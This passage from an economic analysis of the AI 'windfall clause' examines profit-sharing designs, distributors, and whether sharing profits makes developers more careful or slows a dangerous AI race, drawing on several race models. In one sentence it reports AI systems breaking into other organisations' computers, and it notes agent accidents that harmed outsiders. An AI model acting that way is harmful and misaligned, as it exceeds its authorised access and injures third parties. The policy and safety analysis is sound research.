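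Shares would also change the timing of the payments. Under the cash version, a signatory owes nothing in any year when its profits fall below the threshold. A distributor that owns a tenth of the firm keeps its stake whatever the firm's profits, but it receives cash only when the firm pays dividends or the distributor sells shares.

The shares would carry no votes, because transferring a large voting stake could trigger legal rules on the sale of a company. The clause would therefore share out the firm's wealth but not control over its AI, although managers would still owe legal duties to the distributor as a shareholder. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a firm might have to amend its charter to create the new type of share.

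Anthropic already has something similar. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, with the same financial rights as the company's ordinary shares. These shares generally gain a vote when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A distributor holding such shares would have no vote itself, but the number of voting shares would gradually grow as it sold them.

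### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors and leave open whether a final version would use one of them, a mixture or something else. They want the distributor to spend money effectively, resist corruption, have the public's trust and be acceptable to the firms that pay.

Experts in fields such as public health and economics would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and make grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare per dollar. To guard against favouritism, the fund could require several managers to approve each grant, forbid them to approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries, and limit how much any one country receives.

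The Windfall Trust would hold the money in equal shares for everyone alive, or perhaps every adult. It could pay the money out or invest some of it for future beneficiaries. Split among 10 billion people, the $488 billion from the example comes to about $49 each per year. This would matter to a family in extreme poverty but do very little for an office worker who has lost a $50,000 salary.

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger. An oversight body would divide the money between teams working on areas such as health, the environment or infrastructure, and could close those that performed badly. Its board might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

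Two of the three designs could return some of the money to the firm that paid it or to its owners. The Windfall Trust might offer to buy the firm or some of its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues present this as an attraction for investors. The AI for Good Fund's teams might pay to use the signatory's AI systems, or the signatory might supply them free and deduct their value from what it owes. A firm that could set this value itself would have a reason to set it high, so the distributor would need an independent way to price such donations.

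The choice of distributor also determines how much of the money compensates people harmed by AI. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would probably spend most of its money in the poorest countries, where a dollar tends to do the most good, whether or not anyone there had lost a job to AI. The AI for Good Fund could set up a team for people who have lost their work to automation. If that team received the whole $488 billion, it could pay about 49 million people $10,000 each per year.

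## Does giving up a share of profit make a developer more careful?

The claim that the clause internalises external costs is easiest to test by considering a developer with no rivals. Competition complicates the answer, but if the payment gives a lone developer no reason to be careful, the clause would have to work in some other way.

### One developer with two plans

Let *x* be the amount of care the developer takes, for example in testing its systems before using them. Its expected profit is π(x), and the expected harm to people outside the firm is h(x). The change in profit from a little more care is π′(x), and the change in harm is h′(x).

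Some care pays for itself, because customers won't buy a product that keeps failing. A developer interested only in profit will therefore add care until a little more would no longer raise its profit:

π′(x) = 0

Society would want the developer to continue past this point, as long as each dollar of profit it gives up prevents more than a dollar of harm. The best level of care for everyone together is where the two are equal:

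π′(x) = h′(x)

Both sides are negative here, because extra care now reduces profit as well as harm.

A developer that has promised away a share τ of its profit keeps (1 − τ)π(x). It chooses the level of care at which:

(1 − τ)π′(x) = 0

Dividing both sides by 1 − τ gives π′(x) = 0 again, so the developer takes the same care as before, whether the share is 1% or 99%. The levy on half of the robot factory's profit left its output unchanged for the same reason.

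Now suppose the developer can choose between a fast plan and a careful plan. Either could cause a disaster that costs other people $10 trillion, but the disaster is 20 times as likely under the fast plan.

| $ billion | Fast plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 100 | 80 |
| Chance of a disaster that costs others 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm to others | 200 | 10 |
| Net gain to everyone | −100 | +70 |
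| Firm keeps under a 50% clause | 50 | 40 |
| Firm keeps if it pays for expected harm | −100 | +70 |

The careful plan is better for the world by $170 billion, but the firm earns $20 billion more from the fast one. A 50% clause cuts that difference to $10 billion, so the firm still earns more from the fast plan. A charge equal to the expected harm would lead the firm to choose the careful plan, because its profit after the charge would match the net gain to everyone. Liability and compulsory insurance are attempts to approximate such a charge.

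### Costs that come before the windfall

The clause leaves the choice alone only if it shares the developer's costs in the same proportion as its income. But an AGI developer spends heavily for years before any windfall, and the illustrative windfall function looks at each year's profit separately. If a signatory spends money on research in a year when it owes nothing, that spending won't reduce its payments ten years later. (Accountants spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years, so the firm could deduct some of that.)

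Suppose the developer in the example must first spend $45 billion that it can never deduct. Without a clause, it gains $55 billion from the fast plan or $35 billion from the careful one. With a 50% clause, it gains $5 billion from the fast plan but loses $5 billion on the careful one. At any share between about 44% and 55%, only the fast plan is profitable. A developer that refused the fast plan would have to abandon the project, even though its careful plan would leave the world $25 billion better off after all costs.

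If the firm can't deduct the cost of precautions, it may also drop some that it would otherwise have taken. A disaster would probably wipe out the firm's profit, which gives it a selfish reason to avoid one. Suppose the fast plan has a 2% chance of disaster, and earns $102 billion if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. Its expected profit is about $100 billion. A $1.5 billion programme of tests that cut the chance of disaster to 0.1% would raise expected profit by about $1.9 billion before the cost of the tests, so the firm would run them.

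After signing a 50% clause, the firm has $51 billion to lose in a disaster, and the tests reduce its expected loss by a little under $1 billion. If it can't deduct their $1.5 billion cost, it will skip them, and the expected harm to other people rises by $190 billion. If it can deduct the cost at the same 50% rate, the tests cost it $750 million and are still worth running.

The same mismatch makes fines and lawsuits weaker deterrents. If a court orders a signatory in the 20% bracket to pay $1 billion in damages and the firm can deduct them, its windfall payment falls by $200 million. The distributor then bears a fifth of the damages, although the firm paid in full for any precautions it took before the windfall.

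The timing of the payments adds to the problem. Under the fast plan, the developer owes $51 billion if it avoids a disaster and nothing if it causes one. The distributor could help survivors only with money saved from earlier years, and if the disaster came before the developer's first windfall, the developer would have contributed nothing.

### Does profit track danger?

Soon after O'Keefe announced the proposal in *FHI Report* (2020), a post on an online effective altruism forum, a commenter called Larks objected that a charge on profit has the wrong target. Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst, argued that being very profitable is not a negative externality, and that making firms bear their external costs requires solutions tailored to each cost, such as a carbon tax. Larks added that the 2017 biotechnology paper cited in support of the clause was about estimating the costs of particular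 research proposals, and that those costs have little to do with a firm's size.

O'Keefe agreed that a corrective tax on the harm itself, perhaps through insurance, would be a better tool than the clause. But he thought a windfall was very likely to come with a risk of many external costs, including catastrophic ones. He compared the clause to a fuel tax that pays for road repairs, which "imperfectly targets the thing we actually care about". The fuel a vehicle burns is only a rough guide to how much it wears down the road, but the two are correlated, so he considered the tax a decent policy.

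This reply has support in economics. *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (Green and Sheshinski, 1976) shows that if a direct tax on a harmful good isn't feasible, taxes on related goods can provide a partial remedy. In some cases, the best policy uses only indirect taxes even when direct ones are available. For example, a city that can't charge drivers for congestion might tax parking, because people who avoid paying for parking also drive less. The fuel tax works in a similar way. Drivers who want to pay less tax have to burn less fuel, usually by driving less, which also reduces wear on the road.

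The choice of target still matters. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, studied a single price charged to people who cause different amounts of harm. He found that if demand depends only on price, the best surcharge is an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each person's demand responds to price.

A single charge on all AI developers would do little about the most dangerous ones if they were also the least responsive to money. A toll bridge can serve as an example, with each truck causing $9 of delay to other people and each car causing $1. If a slightly higher toll keeps away three cars for every truck, the best single surcharge is $3. But if only car drivers respond to the toll, the best surcharge is $1, because a higher one would turn away car trips worth more than the delay they cause without removing any trucks.

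*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to measure how much an imperfect charge achieves. The method finds the best-fitting straight line between the harm each product does and whatever the government can charge for. The statistic R² measures how well the line fits, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Charging each product for its own harm could bring a gain over charging every product the same. Under certain conditions, R² is the fraction of that gain that the imperfect charge would capture.

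One example from Jacobsen and colleagues is American fuel-economy rules, which treat two car models with the same fuel rating alike, even if one typically lasts much longer and so emits far more carbon dioxide over its life. The R² between fuel rating and lifetime emissions is 0.29, and they conclude that such rules capture only about a quarter to a third of the gain possible if policymakers also considered how long each model lasts. Some proxies do much better. In a study of errors in the laboratory tests behind the fuel ratings, they found that a policy based on the old, noisier ratings still captured more than 95% of the possible gain.

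Nobody can yet make this calculation for AGI, because no firm has earned a windfall from it. The accidents so far suggest that a firm's profits may be a poor guide to the harm it causes. OpenAI and Anthropic systems broke into other organisations' computers, but both companies' profits are far too small for them to owe anything under the clause. Profit and harm may become more closely related once AI firms are much larger, since a system that can do most human work could be both highly profitable and highly dangerous.

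But even a close correlation between profit and danger would not be enough to make developers more careful. The R² rule assumes that the harm from each product is fixed and that a charge changes only how much of each product people buy, but a developer's care changes how dangerous its product is. The fuel tax similarly gives truck owners no reason to add an axle, which would spread the truck's weight and protect the road but wouldn't save fuel.

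The two plans in the example show how little a correlation between profit and harm can achieve. Profit and expected harm are perfectly correlated (R² = 1), with the fast plan higher on both. Each extra billion dollars of profit comes with $9.5 billion of extra expected harm. A charge based on profit could match the expected harm exactly, but it would have to be $9.50 for every dollar of profit above about $79 billion.

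The clause's rates are designed to stay below 100%, so a firm always keeps part of any extra profit. The clause therefore can't make a certain $80 billion more attractive to the firm than a certain $100 billion, no matter how dangerous the more profitable option is.

### Rising rates and gambles

The calculation is different when profits are uncertain, because the rates in the illustrative windfall function rise with profit. Compare a developer that is certain to earn 1% of GWP with one that has an even chance of earning 2% or nothing. Their expected profits are the same, but their expected payments are not:

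- The first developer owes 0.009% of GWP, or about $11 billion at the 2025 level of world output.
- The second owes 0.209% if it wins and nothing if it loses. Its average payment is 0.1045%, or about $124 billion.

A firm that takes the gamble gives away, on average, more than eleven times as much as one that takes the certain option. A firm interested only in expected profit would value the two options equally before signing the clause but prefer the certain one afterward. The gamble's prize would have to rise from 2% to about 2.24% of GWP to make them equally attractive again.

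Besley and Ghatak (2013) make a similar case for taxing the highest rewards more heavily in *Bailouts and the Optimal Taxation of Bonus Pay*. In their model, a banker can take risks that raise the chances of both a very high return and a total loss, and lower the chance of a middling return. Taxpayers repay the investors after a total loss, so the bank ignores that cost and pays its staff in a way that encourages them to take these risks.

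Suppose that a gamble lowers the chance of a middling return by ten percentage points and raises the chance of a high return by four and of a loss by six. If a bank pays a banker a bonus of $40,000 for the middling return, $100,000 for the high one and nothing for a loss, the banker gains nothing on average by gambling, because 10% of $40,000 equals 4% of $100,000. If the bank raises the top bonus to $150,000, the gamble becomes attractive. A tax of one third on the top bonus alone would bring it back to $100,000 and remove the attraction. The best taxes in Besley and Ghatak's model are likewise higher on bonuses for the high return.

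AGI development resembles banking in that people outside the firm bear most of the loss. In the banking model, though, the extra danger shows clearly in the bank's returns, which become either very high or zero, whereas a small chance of catastrophe hardly changes the spread of a developer's profits. Suppose two plans have the same expected profit. One earns 1% of GWP for certain, while the other has a 98% chance of earning slightly more and a 2% chance of killing everyone, including the firm's owners. The developer would owe only about $4.5 billion more on average under the riskier plan.

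By Charles Jones's method, avoiding a 2% chance of death is worth $68 trillion to the American public. The extra payment is about one fifteen-thousandth of that. A payment that small would change the decision of a developer that found the two plans almost equally profitable, but not of one that expected to gain much from taking the risk.

Rates that rise with profit don't reverse the choice between the fast and careful plans either. Suppose the fast plan is certain to earn 2% of GWP and the careful plan 1.6%. The fast plan earns 25% more before the payment and still leaves the firm with 22% more after it.

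A British tax on bank bonuses gives another reason for doubt. In December 2009, the government introduced a 50% levy on bank bonuses above £25,000, partly to discourage risk-taking. In *The taxation of bonuses and its effect on executive compensation and risk-taking*, Von Ehrlich and Radulescu (2017) used data on about 11,000 executive directors to compare those at affected banks with others. Net cash bonuses fell by about 40%, but the banks made up the difference with shares, options and other long-term rewards. The directors' total pay and the banks' level of risk did not change.

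The British levy applied only to cash bonuses, so this is weaker evidence about a levy on all of a firm's profit. A firm couldn't escape the windfall clause just by calling the same profit something else. But if the clause didn't count gains that reach the owners through a higher share price, it would give the firm little reason to avoid the gambles that produced those gains.

### When a profit share does correct an external cost

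A windfall clause could correct an external cost by discouraging gambles. It could also do so if the harm rises in step with profit, or if the people who run the developer already care about harm to others.

Consider harm that rises in step with profit. Suppose a project would earn $80 billion, half of it at other people's expense, and that the developer must first spend $45 billion that it can't deduct. The project would leave the world $5 billion worse off, but the developer would gain $35 billion and go ahead. Under a 50% clause, the developer would lose $5 billion and leave the project alone, which is the right decision. In general, a profit share gives the right answer about whether to start a project if three things are true:

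- The harm is a fixed fraction of the profit.
- The pledged share equals that fraction.
- The firm can't deduct what it spends to earn the profit.

If the developer could deduct the $45 billion, it would keep half of its remaining $35 billion and still go ahead.

Economists have studied a similar problem in rent-seeking, which means capturing a larger share of existing wealth without adding to it. An income tax can discourage rent-seeking because people can't deduct the time and effort they put into earning income. But the tax also falls on productive work. *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* (Rothschild and Scheuer, 2014) examines what tax would be best if the government can't tell rent-seeking from productive work.

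Their answer depends on who suffers from the rent-seeking. If rent-seekers mainly harm each other, a tax that drives some of them out makes rent-seeking more rewarding for everyone else, which draws in productive people. The best correction is then smaller than a tax aimed only at rent-seeking. If the harm falls mainly on productive workers, the best correction is larger. In the main version of their model, based on American data from 2013, the best correction was 53% of the tax aimed only at rent-seeking.

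Rothschild and Scheuer also give an extreme example in which some people only compete for a fixed prize. A tax aimed directly at this activity would take 100% of their income, but the best income tax on them is zero, because when one of them competes less, someone who would otherwise have done useful work joins the competition.

Part of an AGI developer's profit may be rent in this sense, for example if the developer earns it by taking customers from a rival with an equally good product. A profit share might then discourage some wasteful effort. Profit from useful new products would need no such correction, but the clause applies the same rates to both.

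Concentration of wealth is a more direct example of a harm that rises with profit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could cause political instability and give AI firms' shareholders disproportionate influence over society. Both dangers grow with the amount of money those shareholders receive, so the clause would reduce them by sending some of that money elsewhere, even if the developer didn't change its behavior.

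A profit share can affect care itself if a developer's leaders already have some concern for outsiders. The clause reduces the money they gain from a dangerous plan but leaves their other reasons for avoiding it as strong as before. Suppose they treat each dollar of harm to others as if it cost the firm *a* dollars, where *a* is between 0 and 1. They then choose the level of care at which:

(1 − τ)π′(x) = a × h′(x)

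Leaders choose the level of care society wants if the pledged share τ equals 1 − a. For example, leaders who count a dollar of harm as 50 cents would do so under a 50% clause.

The same effect can change which of the two plans in the example the leaders choose. Suppose they count a dollar of harm as 7 cents. The table subtracts 7 cents for each dollar of harm from the profit the firm keeps.

| Value to the leaders, $ billion | Fast plan | Careful plan |
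|---|---|---|
| No clause | 100 − 14 = 86 | 80 − 0.7 = 79.3 |
| 50% clause | 50 − 14 = 36 | 40 − 0.7 = 39.3 |

The windfall clause makes the developer switch to the careful plan. Without a clause, the developer would switch only if they valued a dollar of harm at about 10.5 cents or more. A 50% clause lowers this threshold to 5.3 cents, and a 20% clause lowers it to 8.4 cents.

The effect is weaker if the leaders also value what the distributor does with the money. If they value a dollar given to the distributor as much as a dollar kept by the firm, the clause doesn't make profit any less appealing. But if they value each dollar given to strangers at 7 cents, the same as each dollar of harm to strangers, the 50% clause still makes them choose the careful plan.

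Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, find the same mechanism in people's choice of career. High taxes on high incomes make money matter less relative to the satisfaction of following a calling. This can be good for society because some of the best-paid professions appear to impose costs on others, while some worse-paid ones, such as research, bring large spillover benefits. Considering only efficiency and not fairness, they estimate that the best top tax rate is about 35%.

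But the best income tax raises welfare by only 1.2% compared with no tax, while a subsidy aimed directly at research raises it more than 40 times as much. Lockwood and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on uncertain estimates of how much each profession benefits or harms other people. They explain that very different professions can pay the same salary, so an income tax can't do much to move people into the most useful ones. A windfall clause has the same problem if a careful developer and a careless one can earn the same profit.

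The mechanism also depends on leaders caring about more than their own interests. The self-interested developer in the earlier calculation bore about one three-thousandth of the catastrophic risk it created. If the leaders in the two-plan example gave outside harm that little weight, they would choose the careful plan only after promising to give away more than 99.6% of the profit.

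## Does sharing the winnings slow a race between developers?

Competition gives a developer an added reason to take risks, because a firm that slows down to run more tests may lose to a rival. When one firm speeds up, the others must cut their own safety work or accept a smaller chance of winning. The faster firm doesn't compensate its rivals or the people whom a disaster would harm, so its speed imposes an external cost on them.

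A windfall clause might reduce that cost by making winning less valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues do not list this among their four public policy reasons for the clause. In the short conference version, they say only that sharing the benefits across borders could make international competition less adversarial. Other researchers have since worked out when a smaller prize would and would not slow a race.

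### Smaller prizes in patent races

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on models of patent races that Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published around 1980. When only one firm can win, a firm that invests more raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering the others' chances. Economists call this business stealing, and it leads firms to invest more than is good for them as a group.

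Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each will spend $25 billion, because beyond that point another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If both promise to give away half the prize, each will spend only $12.5 billion. With ten firms, the same promise cuts total spending from $90 billion to $45 billion. Some of this spending may bring the invention sooner, but the rest only affects which firm gets the patent.

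The promise works here even if the firms don't care about the people who receive the money, because it halves what each dollar of spending can win without making the spending any cheaper. But a developer of AGI can also move faster by taking more risk, including the risk of losing the prize. A smaller prize reduces both what the developer can gain from recklessness and what it can lose, and the two effects can cancel out.

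### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this second kind. Each developer has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds AGI first. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking, so a developer gains little by skimping on safety.

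Each developer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *e* is 0.5 and that two developers know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9, and the rival can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.4. The rival will do so, because winning gives it a payoff of almost 0.4, while losing would give it only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

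To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4. The rival would then need to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The more capable developer wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses:

safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk before anyone knows who will lead. With two developers, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 22.9%. In 56% of these races the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and is perfectly safe, so all the danger comes from the closer races.

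In this model, more enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more competitors usually do too. More information can also raise the risk. With the same numbers, the risk is zero if no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, 18.8% if each knows only its own, and 22.9% if all capabilities are public.

### Adding a windfall clause

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added to this race a pledge that the winner will give away a share τ of the prize. A second kind of enmity, *e*_wc, measures how much firms dislike the donations. At *e*_wc = 0, a firm values money given away as much as money it keeps, and at *e*_wc = 1, it finds the donation as bad as a disaster.

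A safe winner's payoff falls from 1 to 1 − τ*e*_wc. A loser still dislikes the part of the prize that its rival keeps, but may think better of the part that goes to good causes. Bova and colleagues show that the firms then choose the same levels of safety as they would in a race without a clause but with a lower enmity:

enmity under the clause = *e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*e*_wc)

The numerator shrinks because the firms have less to win. The denominator also shrinks if they dislike the donations, because a safe victory is then worth less to them. At *e*_wc = 1 the two reductions cancel and the clause changes nothing, just as taking a share of profit did not change how much care a lone developer chose. The clause slows this race only if a firm that gives away its winnings still values something it could lose, such as the good the donations do or a world without a disaster.

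Suppose *e*_wc is 0.4 and the firms pledge half the prize. Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.3125. The leader that was ahead by 0.2 can now choose a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.4, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51 even though it gives away half of what it wins. But a leader that was already safe only loses by the pledge, so the average gain is much smaller:

| Pledged share | Enmity in effect | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
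|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

The half pledge removes about a third of the risk but leaves the firms slightly worse off than no pledge at all. The full pledge removes all of the risk and leaves them better off. The firms start to gain only when the pledged share passes about 64%.

These shares are far above what the 2020 proposal would usually collect. Its example firm would give away just under 10% of its profit, which would lower the risk in this race by little more than one percentage point. The firms would have to give away nearly all their profit to make the race safe, and the model includes no development costs or investors to repay.

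### When firms would join

Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. A full pledge guarantees safety, so it gives every firm a payoff of 1 − *e*_wc. Firms will join if this is more than the payoff they expect without a clause, which is lower in a more dangerous race. In the next table, μ stays at 2 and *e* at 0.5, and only the number of firms changes.

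| Firms | Risk without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Highest *e*_wc at which a full pledge pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9% | 0.578 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 31.6% | 0.456 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 0.329 | 0.67 |

A firm that gets no satisfaction from a rival's profits or from gifts to charity, but wants to avoid a disaster, would rate those profits and gifts equally, so its *e*_wc would be 0.5. Two such firms would turn down the full pledge, while three would accept it. Bova and colleagues advise policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to win signatures, since the world would be worse off if the negotiations then failed.

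A firm might still hesitate to sign first. If only the leader in the earlier example pledged half of its winnings, its safety would rise from 0.40 to only 0.44 and its payoff would fall to 0.36. Losing would be slightly less bad for the rival, but winning would be worth as much to it as before. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest an assurance rule, under which the clause binds only if every competitor signs. No firm then risks being the only one to share its winnings, but any firm can block the clause by refusing to sign.

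The leader may also want to leave once it sees how far ahead it is. With two firms and an *e*_wc of 0.4, a full pledge gives the leader 0.6. Without a clause it would get more than that whenever its lead exceeds 0.3, which happens in 72% of races. With five firms, the leader would still do better without a clause in 44% of races. Bova and colleagues conclude that leaders would rarely want to leave, because a leader facing a dangerous race would rather keep the clause than have none, but this reason doesn't apply to the many leaders who don't face such a race. A weaker pledge, negotiated after the firms know their positions, could suit more leaders, but by then some of the danger may have passed or the damage may have been done.

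### Where the race model is generous

The model assumes that a disaster wipes out every firm's payoff, but accidents with AI agents so far have mainly hurt other organisations, and the developers have carried on. If firms kept a tenth of their payoffs after a disaster, the leader in the original example, with no clause, would have to lower its safety from 0.40 to 0.29, because its rival would have less to lose by cutting corners.

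The calculation leaves out outsiders, which matters most when firms decide whether to sign. In the two-firm example, the half pledge lowers each firm's expected payoff by about 0.5%, so the firms would be better off refusing, even though the pledge lowers the risk of disaster by 8.1 percentage points. If the disaster would kill everyone, that reduction is worth about $276 trillion to the American public at $10 million per life.

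Not every prize can be divided, either. A clause can transfer money, but the winner would still control its AI. Bova and colleagues treat profit, market share and economic power as if a winner could hand over any fraction of them. If control of the AI makes up half of the prize, firms that pledge all of the money are pledging only half of the prize, and the risk in the example falls to 14.8% instead of zero.

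### Race models from 2025 and 2026

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies the end of a race, when two rivals could each release AGI and must decide how long to wait. Releasing it costs *I*. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first to release gets a share 1 − *S* of the prize *V*, and the other gets *S*. If it isn't, both suffer a loss *D*.

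Both suffer that loss whichever of them goes first, so it drops out when a rival compares leading with following. A greater disaster therefore does nothing to hold either of them back. Each will release its system as soon as the prize is larger than:

*I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × π)

Suppose releasing AGI costs $1 trillion, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each of two rivals $20 trillion. If the winner takes the whole prize, the rivals will release AGI once it is worth $1.1 trillion. Counting both rivals' losses, they should wait until it is worth $5.6 trillion. Giving the loser 40% of the prize raises the threshold to exactly that level, and if the prize is split equally, neither rival gains by going first.

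Tan presents a windfall clause as one way to share the prize, but the payment in this model goes to the losing rival, whereas the 2020 proposal would give it to humanity at large. If 40% of the prize went to humanity instead of the rival, the threshold would rise only to about $1.9 trillion, and reaching $5.6 trillion would take a pledge of 80%. A dollar paid to the rival has twice the effect because it makes following more attractive as well as making leading less attractive.

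Sharing also fails to slow the race when a developer thinks it is the safer of the two. Suppose it puts its own chance of releasing a safe system at 90% and its rival's at 80%. Going first then appears to save it $2 trillion in expected losses, which is more than the cost of release, so it would go first even under an equal split. Tan calls this the saviour premium and notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified racing in these terms.

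Gan's model puts more weight on the value of the firms' existing businesses. Three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each has a business whose value doesn't depend on who wins, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that value. In a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Gan sets the model up so that the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the developers could agree on a single pace, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

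Gan doesn't model a windfall clause, but does test what happens when the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's total value instead of half. Developers then spend about 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls to 48.7%. For the prize's share of the total to halve in this way, the prize itself has to shrink by two thirds. On Gan's figures, pledges would therefore have roughly these effects if every developer signed:

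| Part of the prize given away | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One third | 66% |
| Two thirds | 49% |
| All of it | 12% |

The pledge slows the developers in this model even though they don't care about the donations, because it takes part of the prize but leaves them their existing businesses, which a catastrophe would destroy. A clause that took the same fraction of both would not slow the race. The high thresholds in the 2020 proposal help here because they make the clause fall mainly on the winner and spare ordinary earnings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds in a related model that firms are more likely to hold back when their current earnings are high, so taking those earnings away could make a race worse.

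Gan's percentages illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The prize also matters less if AGI is less dangerous. When the race has a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize achieves 69% of the reduction in risk that an agreed common pace would, compared with 91% in the main version. Even the common pace is set without counting losses outside the firms. If one developer slows to that pace while its rivals choose their own, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%.

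*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines when countries might agree to stop developing superintelligence, also explicitly includes the size of the prize. A player that loses a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so *W* has the same role as enmity in the older model. A windfall clause could lower *W* by giving the loser a share of the benefits.

A smaller prize may leave other causes of racing in place. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that could stop at any time and keep earning money from the technology they already have. Two rational firms will probably stop if they have enough trust in each other's rationality, but with too little trust they race until disaster strikes. A promise to give away profits gives a rival little evidence that the firm would stop.

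Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the older model about whether it helps for developers to know about each other's progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide new capabilities for a while. The models probably differ because developers in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use what they learn to check that their rivals are still holding back.

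People may also race for reasons other than money. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their taste for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices. Participants tended to stick with their early choices, and they also responded to their opponents' actions and to the fear of falling behind. This evidence comes from a simple game, not from companies, but it suggests that a developer might keep racing even with less to gain financially.

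### Could the clause make the prize larger?

These models all treat a firm as a single decision-maker. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that a firm's chief executive may gain from the clause even when its shareholders lose. If the chief executive decides where the donations go, the clause gives that one person control of money that would otherwise have gone to many investors.

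Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a firm that earns $1 trillion. Without a clause, her share of the profit is $100 billion. With a 50% clause, her share falls to $50 billion, but she also directs $500 billion in donations. She can't spend the donations on herself, but she could give them to political causes that matter more to her than personal luxuries. She comes out ahead if she values directing a dollar of donations at more than 10 cents of her own money. For a hired executive who owns 1% of the firm, the threshold is one cent.

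A windfall clause also gives executives more reason to fear losing the race. Without one, they might profit from the winner's success through shares in their retirement funds. A clause would reduce that profit, and they would watch a competitor spend a fortune on causes they may oppose. In the race model's terms, the winner would have a very low *e*_wc and the losers a high one. Bova and colleagues give all firms the same *e*_wc, so their results don't cover this case.

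A commenter on Larks's post said that the 2020 report's sketches all send the money to a trust that the developer does not control. Larks agreed that this was different, and said the criticism was aimed at how firms would carry out the idea. Larks knew of no firm that had set up a binding trust, and expected that managers would have a great deal of say over its design.

The 2020 report gives some support to that worry. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. They also note that American courts seem not to object when managers direct company donations to their pet charities. Another reader asked whether board supervision would help. Larks thought a board might stop an executive from spending the money on herself but would probably let her choose among causes, especially at technology companies whose founders control the votes.

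Larks proposes that firms name the beneficiaries in advance, and ideally that they all name the same ones. The candidates include everyone alive, through equal cash payments, the American government and the United Nations, though Larks finds none of them ideal. Another option is the investors in all AGI firms, which would give the losers a stake in the winner's success but would probably break antitrust law. If the beneficiaries were fixed, winning would no longer bring control over the donations, and Larks accepts that this would considerably reduce the incentive to race.

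This answers the objection if the firms give up control, but it may make them less willing to sign. An executive who would happily fund her own foundation may care much less about sending $49 a year to everyone on Earth. Her *e*_wc would rise, making her firm more likely to refuse and block the clause for everyone. The firms could instead agree on a list of causes before anyone wins the race, with an equal say for each signatory. They would then all have some reason to like the donations, and none would have to win to influence where the money goes.

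## Would a windfall clause hold back innovation that benefits others?

A windfall clause that reduces developers' reward may slow a dangerous race, but it also gives them less reason to do research that benefits other people. If those benefits exceed the external costs, developers are already building AGI too slowly, and the clause would slow them further.

### How much of its value an innovator keeps

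The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to customers. He based this on how much of the gain from rising productivity in nonfarm businesses became profit above a normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the value at first, and that their share shrinks by about a fifth every year as competitors catch up.

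Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 a year forever. The inventor would earn $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $35 in total. The economy would save $2,000 in the first 20 years alone.

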